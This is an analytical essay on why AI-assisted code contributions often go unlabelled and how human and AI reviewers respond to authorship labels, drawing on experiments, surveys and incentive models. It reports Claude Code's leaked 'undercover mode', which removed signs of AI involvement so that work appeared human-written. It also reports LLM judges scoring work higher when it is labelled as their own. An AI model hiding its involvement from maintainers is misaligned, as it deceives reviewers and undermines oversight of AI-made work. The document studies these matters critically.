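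Newer models are much better at recognising AI text, but they aren't consistently better at recognising their own. Yuan and colleagues compared how well each of 15 models detected its own texts and those of other models from the same generation. Four did significantly better on their own, three did significantly worse, and the other eight showed no significant difference. The researchers asked the models only whether a person or a machine had written the text, so a model could answer correctly without recognising its own style.

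Models process their own text differently from other models' text. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) measured entropy, a model's uncertainty about each next token, as five models read their own and other models' responses. Every model had the lowest entropy on its own responses. In a comparison across sizes, the effect was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and largest in those with about 70 billion. The researchers presented each text as the model's own reply and read the entropy from the model's internal probabilities. A company could perhaps build a test on this signal for its own models. But a reviewer who asks a model in a chat window whether it wrote a text gets only a generated answer, and in the direct test by Bai and colleagues, such answers were no better than always saying "no".

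## Why are labels left off?

AI-made work can lack a label by accident or because somebody left it off on purpose. The finished work looks the same either way, but the remedies differ. Better default settings prevent accidents, but they do much less about people who expect admitting AI use to hurt them, because those people can change the setting or delete the label.

### Accidents

In the MIP\*=RE project, 72% of the commits had no label, although nobody had a reason to hide the AI's part. The causes were borrowed logins and late configuration. Squashing a pull request or converting a file can also remove a label by accident.

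Default settings probably cause many more omissions. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) examined popular GitHub repositories that contain instructions for coding agents. Of the repositories with at least one AI-marked commit among their latest 100, 88.0% had a marker from Claude, whose coding agent adds a trailer by default. Part of that share must reflect how many people use Claude. But if a tool adds no label by default, its users leave none unless they think to add one themselves.

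Contributors can also disagree in good faith about which AI use needs a label, and projects' own rules differ on this. Someone who accepted two suggested lines may consider them too trivial to mention.

### Reasons to leave a label off on purpose

One motive is the fear of looking less able. Kraishan treats disclosure as impression management, sociologist Erving Goffman's term for controlling what others learn about us to influence their opinion. A developer who writes "Copilot helped with the tests" makes a different impression from one who writes "generated by Copilot", and one who writes nothing gets credit for all the work. Whether the fear is justified seems to depend on the audience. Earlier research found that people lose trust in someone who admits to using AI, but *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (2026) detected no such effect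 among professionals who nearly all used AI to write code.

Contributors may also expect a label to slow down review. In Kraishan's sample, commits that explicitly credited an AI drew 23% more questions and 21% more comments than the others, though the tone of responses stayed neutral. The choice of tool predicted the response far better than the credit did, so the label may not have caused the extra questions. But if a project sends all labelled work to a second reviewer, the label itself causes a delay.

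If a project bans AI contributions, a contributor who labels one admits breaking the rules. *You can contribute if you...* (2026) gives several reasons for such bans. Some projects require a sign-off that AI-generated code cannot properly carry. OpenJDK, the open-source version of Java, lets contributors use AI privately to understand, debug and review code, but not to contribute what it generates. Other maintainers accept contributions mainly because people learn from making them, or want a real technical conversation with the author. The postmarketOS project, which makes an operating system for phones, objects to AI companies' treatment of workers and to the energy and water their tools use. Submitting a better patch does not answer these objections. Maintainers who enforce a ban reject all labelled AI code, so any AI code they accept is unlabelled. The applicants who submitted AI-written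 essays to the master's programme in public policy were in the same position.

Some people are not free to say what they used. An employee may be using a tool the company has not approved, or a model its developer has not announced.

Others object to giving a vendor free publicity, as Brauner did when he removed model names from the Linux kernel's trailer. In *Thoughts on disclosing AI usage through commits*, PeskyPotato (2026) concedes that a trailer is something of an advertisement, but thinks it is enough to say that an LLM was involved. That would answer most of the objection, which is to the vendor's name and not to disclosure. But a user who turns off a tool's branded trailer also loses the disclosure, unless they write a neutral line by hand.

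### What projects tell coding agents to do

Sometimes the project decides whether to label AI-generated work, and the contributor's coding agent follows that decision. Many projects keep a file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md in their main folder, with instructions that agents are meant to read before they start work. In October 2026 Zarzycki searched 22,854 recently active GitHub repositories with at least 1,000 stars each, covering thirteen programming languages, and found at least one of these files in 26.3% of them. Zarzycki then used Claude models to split the files' text into 341,852 statements and classify what each one required or prohibited.

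| Subject of the rules | Files that require AI attribution | Files that prohibit it |
|---|---|---|
| Commit messages | 3.5% | 7.4% |
| Pull request descriptions | 5.7% | 1.9% |

Each percentage is a share of the files with at least one rule on that subject. For commit messages, prohibitions are about twice as common as requirements, but roughly nine in ten files contain neither. For pull requests, requirements are three times as common as prohibitions.

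A wish to keep the permanent history clean while still telling reviewers about AI use can explain only a little of the reversal, because the two kinds of rule mostly come from different repositories. The kernel's developers did something similar when they moved such information to the cover letter. The files rarely give a reason, and 74.0% of all their instructions come without one. People may write commit rules in response to trailers that agents add automatically, whereas contributors usually have to disclose AI use in a pull request themselves.

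These percentages represent only 59 repositories that require AI attribution in commit messages and, by implication, about 125 that prohibit it. Those 125 are roughly half of one percent of the repositories searched, so prohibitions in these files cannot account for most missing labels. The classifications are also uncertain. Zarzycki checked 60 statements by hand and agreed with the models about what 56 of them covered, but did not check whether the models had correctly sorted requirements from prohibitions. To reverse the two-to-one ratio, the models would need to have mistaken many more requirements for prohibitions than the other way around.

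Zarzycki did not measure whether agents obey the rules. If they do, a contributor who has never opened the instruction file could submit unlabelled AI code without choosing to leave the label off. Two projects with the same amount of AI work could then label it at very different rates.

### Claude Code's undercover mode

On 31 March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published about 512,000 lines of Claude Code's source code. Developers who read it found a feature called undercover mode. Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic’s Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear* reported that when the tool worked on public software projects, this mode removed names specific to Anthropic, including "Claude Code", so that a person appeared to have written all of the code. DeepLearning.AI's *Inside Claude Code* reported that the agent could commit files in this mode without leaving a signature or other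 sign of its involvement.

*Weaponizing Trust Signals*, a report by the security company Trend Micro, describes the mode as a way to keep the AI from accidentally revealing internal information, such as model codenames, when Anthropic's staff contributed to public projects. *Inside Claude Code* suggests the mode may also have let the company test unannounced models or work with undisclosed partners.

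Alex Kim, an independent developer who analysed the leaked code, thought it reasonable to hide codenames but objected to making the AI "actively pretend to be human". He called undercover mode "a one-way door" because users could force it on but not off. Scientific American asked Anthropic for comment and received no reply. In a statement in Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code*, the company attributed the leak to human error and said it had exposed no sensitive customer data, but did not mention undercover mode.

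Kim's distinction is sound, because a company can disclose the use of AI without revealing a codename, for example with a line such as "Assisted-by: LLM" that names no model or vendor. Anthropic may have had other reasons for removing every sign of AI use, since even a generic label could lead outsiders to ask which model its staff were using. But maintainers who received these contributions had no way to learn that an AI had worked on them, even though the same product adds a trailer by default for ordinary customers. The source code alone cannot show how many contributions Anthropic's staff made in this mode.

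### The argument that labels are useless

Some developers see no point in labels. In *AI disclosures provide no value*, Sean McArthur (2026) wrote that he can recognise AI-generated work fairly easily, because the prose is too long or a brand-new contributor sends far too much code. He may merge the code if it has value, but he gets no value from a note saying that Claude generated it. He trusts reputation and previous good work, and a disclosure doesn't add to either.

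McArthur is right that a label doesn't show whether the contributor tested the code or can answer questions about it. A history of sound patches is much better evidence of that. His confidence that he can spot AI work is harder to accept. The best commit detector in the test by Horikawa and colleagues also relied heavily on the commit message, and it missed half of the agents' commits. A maintainer who overlooks short, plainly written AI work never finds out about the mistake. McArthur says he doesn't care if he can't tell the difference, which is a consistent position when judging a single patch but doesn't help someone who later has to find everything a faulty model wrote. Reputation is also little help in judging a first-time contributor, who has none yet.

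AI Contribution Policies' *Human Responsible* (September 2026) is a policy template that turns a similar view into rules. Contributors may use any tools on their own machines without being asked about them. They must write every description and comment themselves, understand the code line by line and take responsibility for it. They must not add notes about AI tools, and a submission that discloses AI use "may be closed automatically". The template's justification is that disclosure cannot make an unacceptable contribution acceptable. Maintainers may also close anything they believe an AI generated, without proof or explanation, because "suspicion is enough". In a project that adopts these rules, contributors who used AI are required to leave the label off, so a missing label is not evidence that they worked without it.

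Most arguments for disclosure are about how it helps people other than the contributor. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (2026) describes it as a way for maintainers to decide how closely to review contributions, now that these are longer and more polished. The developers of Spec Kit, a toolkit for planning software with AI, tell contributors that without disclosure it is harder "to determine how much scrutiny to apply". Hora and colleagues add a legal reason. Models sometimes repeat parts of their training data almost word for word, and disclosure helps a project vet such code later.

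The blogger PeskyPotato reads labels as a potential user of the software, and wants to avoid projects that AI mostly wrote, but is generally content when a person makes the design decisions and AI handles repetitive tasks. PeskyPotato's post also quotes another developer, Xe, who points out that software can find the labels automatically and alert reviewers, and that over time the labels show which tools cause the most trouble.

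McArthur's argument does not cover these later and wider uses, which also help explain why people leave labels off. The benefits go mainly to maintainers, users and lawyers, while the burden falls on the contributor. A project that labels its commits honestly may lose readers like PeskyPotato, who would have had less reason to leave if it had left them unlabeled.

### When labelling pays

Suppose that a contributor has used AI and measures every consequence in days of work. Labelling adds a cost C, such as a longer review or a greater chance of rejection. Leaving the label off carries a chance q of being caught and a penalty F if that happens. Candour may also bring a benefit B, such as a more helpful review. A contributor who considers nothing else will label the work only if

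C < qF + B

If C is 2 days, F is 20 days and B is zero, labelling loses 2 days for certain, and omission loses 20q days on average. The two losses are equal when q is 10%, and omission loses less on average whenever q is lower. At 5%, for instance, it loses an average of one day, compared with two for labelling.

More generally, labelling pays only when q is above (C − B) / F. These invented cases show how a project's rules can move that threshold:

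| Situation | C | F | B | Labelling pays if q is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled work waits for a second reviewer | 2 | 20 | 0 | 10% |
| The second review is quick | 0.5 | 20 | 0 | 2.5% |
| The wait is long, but candour earns useful help | 2 | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| The project rejects labelled work, and a ban follows concealment | 10 | 20 | 0 | 50% |
| The project rejects labelled work, and rejection is also the only penalty for concealment | 10 | 10 | 0 | never |

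In the last case, the contributor loses ten days of work by labelling it and can lose no more than that by hiding the AI's part, so labelling never leaves the contributor better off. A project that used the *Human Responsible* template and closed every disclosed submission would create roughly this incentive, which suits its aim of keeping AI notes out.

For code, q is probably low, because a detector's flag isn't enough to establish that someone left off a label. Two thirds of the flags from the best commit detector fell on work that the researchers counted as human, so a fair-minded maintainer would want better evidence before imposing a penalty of 20 days.

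Maintainers could raise q by acting on suspicion alone, but they would then also punish people who had used no AI. If they wrongly penalise a share f of human work, a human author loses fF days on average. With F at 20 days, that is more than 2 days once f exceeds 10%. If authors lose 2 days by labelling their work and the label protects them from the penalty, human authors would then do better to label their work as AI-made. Harsh enforcement on weak evidence could therefore produce false labels as well as more true ones.

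Lowering C has no such side effect. According to *To Ban or not to Ban?*, many projects that require disclosure also promise not to police the tools. The promise helps only if contributors believe it, and a rule that visibly slows labelled work gives them a reason to doubt it.

The penalty also varies between contributors. A newcomer can abandon an account after being caught, but a long-standing maintainer has a reputation to lose and probably faces less suspicion for admitting AI use. Established contributors may therefore supply a disproportionate share of labels. In the quantum computing project, one maintainer wrote nearly all of the disclosing commits, which fits this pattern but is only one case. If the pattern holds generally, labels will tend to direct reviewers towards the AI users they already have most reason to trust.

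The inequality describes only people who know they have a choice and care mainly about the consequences for themselves. Many people don't calculate like this. Some disclose because they think it's right, and others never notice the trailer their tool adds.

### Why silence does not give people away

Economists' "unravelling" argument is that penalties for leaving labels off may be unnecessary because reviewers can draw conclusions from a missing label. In a simple example, five contributors used AI for 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of their work. Reviewers prefer less AI, and each contributor can prove the true figure without effort or expense.

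If all five contributors stay silent, reviewers can only assume the average, 50%. The contributors at 0% and 25% therefore gain by proving their figures. The average for the remaining three is then 75%, so the contributor at 50% gains by doing the same. That leaves two contributors with an average of 87.5%, so the one at 75% also gains by disclosing. Only the contributor at 100% is still silent, and everyone can infer the figure from that silence.

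The process has to start with people who can prove they didn't use AI. Someone who wrote a patch without AI can't prove it by saying so, because anyone can type "I used no AI". A negative watermark test doesn't prove it either, since many tools add no watermark. A log of every keystroke is stronger evidence, but a person could retype code from a chatbot in another window. People who used no AI therefore cannot show that they differ from those who used it and said nothing.

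In the example of 100 pull requests, 40 were AI-made, and 30 of those were among the 87 without a label. An unlabelled pull request therefore had a 34% chance of being AI-made, compared with 77% for a labelled one. A reviewer who assumed that every unlabelled pull request was AI-made would have been wrong about 57 of the 87. If reviewers hold AI use against contributors, an AI user makes a better impression by leaving the label off.

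Leaving off a label becomes even more attractive when more of the other contributors label their AI-made work. Suppose that 30 of the 40 AI-made pull requests in the example had labels, rather than 10. Only 10 of the 67 unlabeled pull requests would then be AI-made, or 15%, so an AI user who left off the label would attract less suspicion than before.

Unravelling is more likely with claims that reviewers can check. A contributor can attach test results, which a reviewer can reproduce, or explain the code in a live conversation. Once careful contributors routinely attach test results, a patch without them starts to look suspicious. Many projects already ask for such evidence. In Zarzycki's census, 27.2% of the files with rules on pull request descriptions required a test plan or proof of testing, almost five times the share that required disclosure of AI use.

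## How do human reviewers treat labelled and unlabelled work?

Contributors who omit a label often expect reviewers to be harder on AI-made work. Past pull requests can't show whether this expectation is right, because AI-made and human-made changes differ in size, purpose and quality as well as in their labels. Several research teams have instead shown reviewers identical code and changed only the statement about its origin.

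### Where reviewers look

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations as they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all of the code, which came from versions of two open-source projects that predate ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot. The team planted faults in the files and labelled some passages as the output of a fictional tool called CodeForgeAI. Only some participants saw the label on any given passage, so the team could compare how people read the same lines with and without it.

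The team measured how long participants' eyes rested on a passage and how far they jumped between rests. Short jumps suggest line-by-line reading, and long ones suggest skimming. Participants spent longer on labelled code, especially when it was complex. They spent about 5 seconds (a third) longer on a six-line passage with nested conditions, and about 15 seconds (60%) longer on a 25-line passage. The label made almost no difference on very short passages. It did not change the length of the jumps, so the team concluded that participants were no more thorough with labelled code, although many said in interviews that they had read it more carefully.

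That conclusion depends heavily on the choice of measure. Someone who reads a function twice at the same pace makes eye jumps of the same length as someone who reads it once, but has done more checking. Khojah and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who looked longer at buggy code found more bugs. They did not score their participants on finding the planted faults, so it is unknown whether the extra seconds helped.

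The study's label was also far more prominent than a trailer in a commit message. It was a highlighted header directly above the code, and it included the prompt that had supposedly produced the passage. Fourteen participants used the prompt in their review, some by going back and forth to check whether the code did what the prompt asked. A line such as "Assisted-by: LLM" includes no prompt to check the code against, so it may have a smaller effect.

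The label changed what 12 of the 32 participants looked for. Those who trusted AI more expected sound logic and concentrated on readability and consistency with the rest of the project, while those who trusted it less concentrated on the logic. Two reviewers could therefore respond to the same label by checking for different faults. If a project only tells them to be "extra careful", what they check depends on their prior beliefs about AI.

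### What reviewers decide

*The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (Singh et al., 2026) comes closer to measuring what matters for oversight, which is whether reviewers let bad code through. In the experiment, 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed revision that the researchers attributed to either a person or an AI. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam et al., 2026) reports that the experiment found no statistically supported effect of the label, though this doesn't prove that the label has no effect. Developers did accept more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex.

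A smaller laboratory study by Tang and colleagues (2024) had a more encouraging result. Its 28 participants checked and repaired code from a language model, and only some of them knew its source. According to Rahman and colleagues, that knowledge increased some kinds of checking and improved performance. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to evaluating and running such agents, adds that the participants were unreliable at recognising machine-generated code without help, and treats the study as strong evidence for showing provenance to reviewers. But the code fragments were short, and repairing code requires working out what it does, while a reviewer can approve it without doing so.

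Older evidence suggests some prejudice against machine-written work. In a brain-imaging and eye-tracking study by Huang and colleagues (2020), 37 students accepted changes less often when the label named a machine as the author. Rahman and colleagues describe the difference as small. The supposed author was an automatic repair program that predated large language models and worked without human involvement, so the result may not apply to a developer who used an assistant.

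### What reviewers think of the author

A contributor may worry more about looking incompetent than about one patch. Butler and colleagues tested whether this worry is justified at Microsoft in autumn 2025 for *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*. Each of 447 engineers reviewed four pieces of code. The commit message said whether AI had helped generate the code, and the page gave the author's rank as Level 1 (junior) or Principal (senior). The researchers randomly assigned both the AI statement and the rank.

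Across 1,788 reviews, the sentence about AI had no detectable effect on ratings of the code or its author, or on the number of comments. The estimated effect on ratings of the author's competence was −0.034 standard deviations (95% interval −0.130 to 0.061), which is compatible with a small penalty, no effect or a small advantage.

Reviewers did respond to rank, rating a supposedly senior author 0.178 standard deviations higher on competence and the code itself 0.148 higher. They also considered the same code less readable and less secure when it was attributed to a junior author. If a company like this one hid AI labels to keep reviews fair but still displayed job titles, reviewers would still see the information that did affect their ratings.

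Some of the engineers may not have noticed the sentence about AI. They mentioned AI in 28 of the 238 reviews with written feedback where the message disclosed AI use, and in 7 of the 236 where it said AI wasn't used. The difference shows that at least some of them read the sentence, but not how many. Three of the four pieces of code contained planted bugs, but the analysis covers only ratings and the number of comments, not how many bugs the engineers found.

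An experiment at a large Chinese technology company had a very different result. *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025) reports that reviewers rated an engineer's competence 9% lower on average when they believed the engineer had used AI. There were 1,026 participants, according to CAMO, the University of Hong Kong research centre that published the paper. They all evaluated the same Python code. The penalty was larger for women and older workers. Tech Monitor reported that men who had not adopted AI judged women who used it 26% more harshly than they judged men who used it.

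### Whether familiarity explains the difference

The Chinese results differ sharply by whether the reviewers used AI themselves. Butler and colleagues summarise the penalty as 0.46 standard deviations among reviewers who had not adopted AI and 0.02 among those who had. Only 41% had adopted it. *Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools* (Çıtak, 2025) notes that the company's data on tool use come from 2024, when many engineers ignored its own coding assistant even though it was already on every work device. At Microsoft, 97.8% of participants said they used AI to generate code at least occasionally.

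A rough calculation shows how far this difference could go towards reconciling the two experiments. If 59% of reviewers impose a penalty of 0.46 and 41% impose one of 0.02, the average is

0.59 × 0.46 + 0.41 × 0.02 ≈ 0.28

which is close to the 0.31 that the Chinese study found overall. With Microsoft's proportions, the average is

0.022 × 0.46 + 0.978 × 0.02 ≈ 0.03

A penalty that small fits comfortably within the Microsoft interval, and even an experiment with 447 engineers could easily miss it.

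The calculation makes familiarity a good explanation but doesn't prove it. Engineers were not randomly assigned to use AI, and those who took it up may have had a higher opinion of it from the start. The two studies also define users differently. An engineer who generates code "occasionally" counts as a user in the Microsoft study but might not have counted as an adopter in the study in China. The companies, countries and wording of the disclosures differed too. A stronger test would measure the same reviewers before and after they began using AI.

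Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The Transparency Dilemma*, are less optimistic that the penalty will fade. Their thirteen experiments covered work ranging from analytics to creative writing, and people who disclosed AI use were trusted less in every setting, even when the AI had only proofread. According to Butler and colleagues, the penalty was smaller among people who viewed technology favourably, though it did not disappear. But liking technology is different from using AI every day for the task under review, and most participants in those experiments were not judging code. Trust can also differ from perceived competence, since a reviewer might consider a colleague able and still wonder whether that colleague had read the code before submitting it.

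Experience of reviewing AI-made work may increase trust in it less than experience of using AI does. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners, and those who had reviewed more AI-made pull requests trusted them only slightly more, relative to human ones, than those who had reviewed few (correlation −0.13, at the edge of statistical significance). A possible reason is that people who use an assistant see its successes and choose when to rely on it, while maintainers often see what other people submitted without checking.

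Labelling a patch as AI-generated probably does little harm to a contributor's reputation in a team that uses AI every day. Contributors can reasonably fear a penalty in a project whose maintainers avoid AI, and some have more to fear than others.

### Reviews in real projects

Experiments show how a label affects one reviewer's judgement, but in a real project somebody must first decide to review the work. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests from coding agents in GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars. They found that 61% had no recorded review, and AI agents alone reviewed most of the rest. People took part in reviewing 16% of all the pull requests.

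These figures no longer seem to show that maintainers neglect AI-made work when they are compared with how the same projects treat human contributors. The team made that comparison in the repositories where it had both AI-made and human pull requests.

| | Agents' pull requests, all repositories | Agents' pull requests, shared repositories | Human pull requests, shared repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
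| Number | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Only AI agents reviewed | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| At least one person reviewed | 15.9% | 30.1% | 30.8% |

Within the shared repositories, people were about equally likely to review either kind. Agents' pull requests therefore seem neglected mostly because of the projects they are in. Some projects leave few written reviews on anybody's work. A maintainer can also read a change and approve it without comment, and Duma and colleagues had to count such changes as unreviewed.

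People did comment differently on agents' and humans' pull requests. On agents' pull requests, 26% of human comments were instructions to an AI agent, such as a request to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% on humans' pull requests. Excluding those instructions and messages to other automated tools, people wrote about 43 comments per 100 agents' pull requests and 74 per 100 humans' pull requests. These counts overstate the amount of criticism because they include brief remarks such as "thanks" and "lgtm" (looks good to me). An oversight report that recorded only whether a person took part would not show these differences.

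*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong and colleagues, 2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations. It found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-generated code than on human-written code, as reported in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026). This is compatible with the earlier finding, because a project can leave many agents' pull requests unreviewed and still have longer exchanges about those it does discuss. The extra rounds may reflect closer scrutiny, but they could also have occurred because the code had more faults or because the agent needed several attempts to carry out one request.

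Neither study can isolate the effect of the label. Duma and colleagues did not control for the size or complexity of the changes. A developer who starts an agent may also inspect its work in the editor before opening the pull request, and GitHub does not record that review. The human comparison group may also still contain AI work. The team removed 1,044 pull requests from it that turned out to come from agents or other bots, but work with no recognisable sign of AI would have stayed in. To measure the label's effect in a real project, researchers would have to hide it from a random half of the reviewers and count the defects that each half missed.

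A recorded review can also skip the part of a change that most needs it. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) examined 2,870 pull requests that changed instruction files for coding agents, such as AGENTS.md. Of these, 882 had only human reviewers. In 411 of those 882, a reviewer specifically commented on or approved the instructions, and in 242 (27%), someone raised a substantive point about them. Most of the 2,870 pull requests also changed other files, which may have taken up the reviewers' attention. About a third had an explicit sign of AI authorship, but that third alone can't explain the low rate of substantive discussion.

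### What reviewers ask for besides a label

The survey by Rahman and colleagues helps explain why a label alone changes so little. Its 239 respondents, from 31 countries, answered matching questions about pull requests by human developers and mostly AI-generated ones. *Plausible Is Not Enough* and *Who Pays the Review Cost?* are both based on this survey and describe the same recruitment and respondents, so they are not independent evidence.

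Respondents initially trusted AI-made code less than human-made code, though most did not distrust it outright. About 53% had high or very high initial trust in the correctness of human-made code, compared with 16% for AI-made code. Another 40% had low or very low trust in AI-made code, and the rest chose the middle of the scale. When asked what influenced their trust in an AI-made change, 58% chose the expertise of the person who had prompted the AI, 58% chose the size of the change, and only 32% chose the reputation of the tool.

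Respondents also wanted different evidence before approving AI-made code. For human-made code, the most common deciding factor was tests that covered the risky behaviour, which 41% chose. For AI-made code, 24% chose such tests, and 55% said they had to reason through the critical cases themselves. More respondents ran and read tests for AI-made code than for human-made code, but they were less willing to accept a passing test as sufficient. One reason is that the agent may have written both the code and the test with the same wrong assumption.

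Respondents were also concerned about accountability, and 29% would stop reviewing an AI-made change if its ownership was unclear, twice the share for a human-made one. When asked which two things a contributor should supply at the start, 34% chose a statement such as "I can explain and maintain this change" for AI-made work, compared with 16% for human-made work. For AI-made work, 36% wanted a summary of which parts the AI had generated and which a person had edited, which is much more detail about provenance than a trailer gives. Even for AI-made work, the most popular choice was a clear statement of the change's purpose and constraints, at 48%.

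Rahman and colleagues also asked how likely respondents were to accept a revision without further explanation if it had passed the automatic tests. The table gives the share who answered "likely" or "very likely" for six of the eight kinds of change.

| Kind of change | Human-made | AI-made |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
| Reorganising code without changing what it does | 52.3% | 19.7% |
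| Performance improvement | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Code that runs several tasks at once | 12.1% | 11.3% |
| Login or other security-sensitive code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

Whether a human or an AI made a change mattered most to respondents when the change reorganised existing code. The contributor of such a change claims that nothing is different for the user, and tests can confirm that only for the behaviour they cover. But the kind of change mattered more than who made it. Respondents were much more willing to accept an AI-made cleanup than human-made security code, so a rule that sent every labelled change to a second reviewer and let unlabelled security code through would contradict their priorities.

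Before starting a detailed review of AI-made work, 67% of respondents wanted passing tests and 57% wanted a clear description. If the description was vague and AI-written, 65% would postpone or skip the review, and 51% would do so if the change was very large and not divided into parts. Only 13% said they left AI-made pull requests until last. A contributor could therefore overcome much of the disadvantage with most respondents by submitting a small, well-explained change with evidence that it works.

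Newcomers may get less mentoring, though this is harder to measure. Of the 195 people who gave a substantive answer about how their communication had changed, 54 described becoming more direct or doing less mentoring. Several had stopped writing long explanations for contributors who seemed to be pasting in a tool's output. This saves maintainers time when the contributor isn't trying to learn, but it also denies an explanation to a beginner who used AI honestly and wanted to understand the result.

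These are self-reports, and people may not review the way they say they do. Khojah's participants also believed they had read labelled code more thoroughly, but the eye-tracking data did not support this. The survey always asked about human-made work first, which may have led respondents to adjust their next answer. In the question about accepting a revision, the AI version also referred to further *human* explanation. Rahman and colleagues therefore treat those differences as upper limits on the effect of authorship. The survey is better evidence of what reviewers consider good practice than of how much a label would change their decisions.

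### Whether labels make unlabelled work seem safer

A label on some items can change how people judge the others. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) called this the implied truth effect, after an experiment in which one group saw warnings on some false news headlines and another group saw no warnings. The warnings made people less likely to believe the headlines that had them, but the first group believed the unmarked false headlines more than the second group did. Readers seem to have assumed that somebody had checked those headlines and found no fault. In a second experiment, the researchers also marked some true headlines as verified, and the effect disappeared, presumably because an unmarked headline could now be one that nobody had checked.

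AI labels on pictures can have a similar side effect. In *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images*, Höltervennhoff and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 1,300 people in the United States and Europe. When some images had AI labels, participants found false claims more credible if they came with an unlabelled photograph that a person had taken. A reviewer could make the same mistake by assuming that code is correct because a person wrote it.

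None of the code-review experiments above can show whether reviewers do this. The Microsoft study had no unlabelled code, because every commit message stated whether the author had used AI. In the eye-tracking study, the researchers told all participants that company policy required a label on AI-generated code, so a passage without one implied a human author, and participants may have relaxed when they reached it. Some of the 60% difference in reading time could come from participants spending less time on unlabelled code than they would have in a project without labels, rather than more time on labelled code.

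To separate the two, an experiment would need another group that reviewed the same code with no labels and no mention of a labelling policy. If reviewers who saw labels elsewhere in the code found fewer faults in the unlabelled passages than this group did, the labels would have made them worse at reviewing those passages. The test should also include unlabelled AI-generated code, since real projects contain plenty of it.

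Even a small effect of this kind could cancel the benefit of labelling when coverage is low. In the earlier example of 100 pull requests, 13 had labels, and defects were twice as common in AI-made work as in human-made work. On average, 1.15 of the seven defective pull requests were labelled and 5.85 were not. Suppose reviewers normally notice 50% of defective pull requests, and a label raises that rate to 60%. They would catch 0.115 more of the labelled defective pull requests. If the absence of a label lowered the rate from 50% to 48%, they would miss 0.117 more of the unlabelled ones, slightly more than they had gained.

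The trade-off is much safer when labels cover more of the AI-made work. If 30 of the 40 AI-made items had labels, along with the same three human-made ones, the labelled group would contain 3.15 defective items and the unlabelled group 3.85. The detection rate for unlabelled work would then have to fall by about eight percentage points to cancel the same improvement in detection for labelled work.

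*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that reviewers may stop noticing labels in projects where AI does most of the work and nearly every change has one. It advises teams to measure how reviewers behave and what they repair, because the number of labels can keep rising after people have stopped reading them.

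## How do AI reviewers respond to authorship labels?

In many projects, an AI system reads a label before any person does. AI agents are already the only recorded reviewers of many pull requests, and they often receive more than the code. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) describes how PR-Agent, an AI review tool, gives its model the pull request's title, branch name and description along with the change. The model therefore also receives any disclosure of AI use in the description.

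AI reviewers catch enough bugs that a drop in the quality of their reviews would matter. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested them on bugs that people had found in pull requests, half before the merge and half after. The best agent's top five findings covered 71.9% of the bugs. Human review alone caught 50% by design, and adding the agent's findings raised that to 82.1%.

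### "Your own" and "another language model"

A label's effect on a judge (a model that scores or ranks work) is hard to measure because the judge may also recognise a model's writing style. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, avoided this problem by using material that no model had written. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200 one-sentence descriptions. The same models then scored the selections from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence and two other qualities.

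For the label test, the team paired each judge's own selections with other models' selections that the judge had scored about equally. The judge then scored every selection twice, once labeled "your own selection" and once attributed to "another language model", so half of the labels were false.

| Who really made the selection | Average score when labelled as the judge's own | Average score when labelled as another model's |
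|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed the score by 0.43 points. The true source changed it by 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero.

Six of the ten judges, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, scored work higher when it was labelled as their "own" than when it had no label, and lower when it was labelled as "another" model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised their scores for "own" work, by 0.28 and 0.44 points. GPT-5.5 only lowered its scores for "another" model's work, by 0.34 points. Llama 4 Maverick gave lower scores under both labels, especially "another".

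The team repeated the test with 90 research proposals, which a separate model had rewritten in a uniform style. On a 10-point scale, the "own" label raised the judges' overall scores by 0.20 and novelty scores by 0.24, but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12.

These labels distinguish the judge's own work from another model's, whereas most labels on code distinguish AI work from human work. For an AI reviewer, "Assisted-by: LLM" makes neither distinction. A trailer naming Claude comes closer to the first if the reviewer also runs on Claude, although the model would have to make the connection itself. The kernel's developers removed that cue when they replaced model names with "LLM".

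### The same text under different filenames

Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, compared AI names with human ones. In the first of two preregistered studies, he used four texts he had written himself, including an article on junior chess in Wales and an answer to an economics exam question. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon scored the quality of the writing from 0 to 10. The filename was either neutral or named the source as Sergey, Chen, ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Each model scored each combination 152 times, for 10,944 scores in total. The second study used 90 texts that AI models had written, and added another human name and a version number to the filenames.

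| Average change in score | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human texts: AI name, compared with a neutral name or "Sergey" | −0.09 | +0.12 | −0.20 |
| Human texts: judge's own family, compared with rivals | −0.04 | −0.10 | +0.05 |
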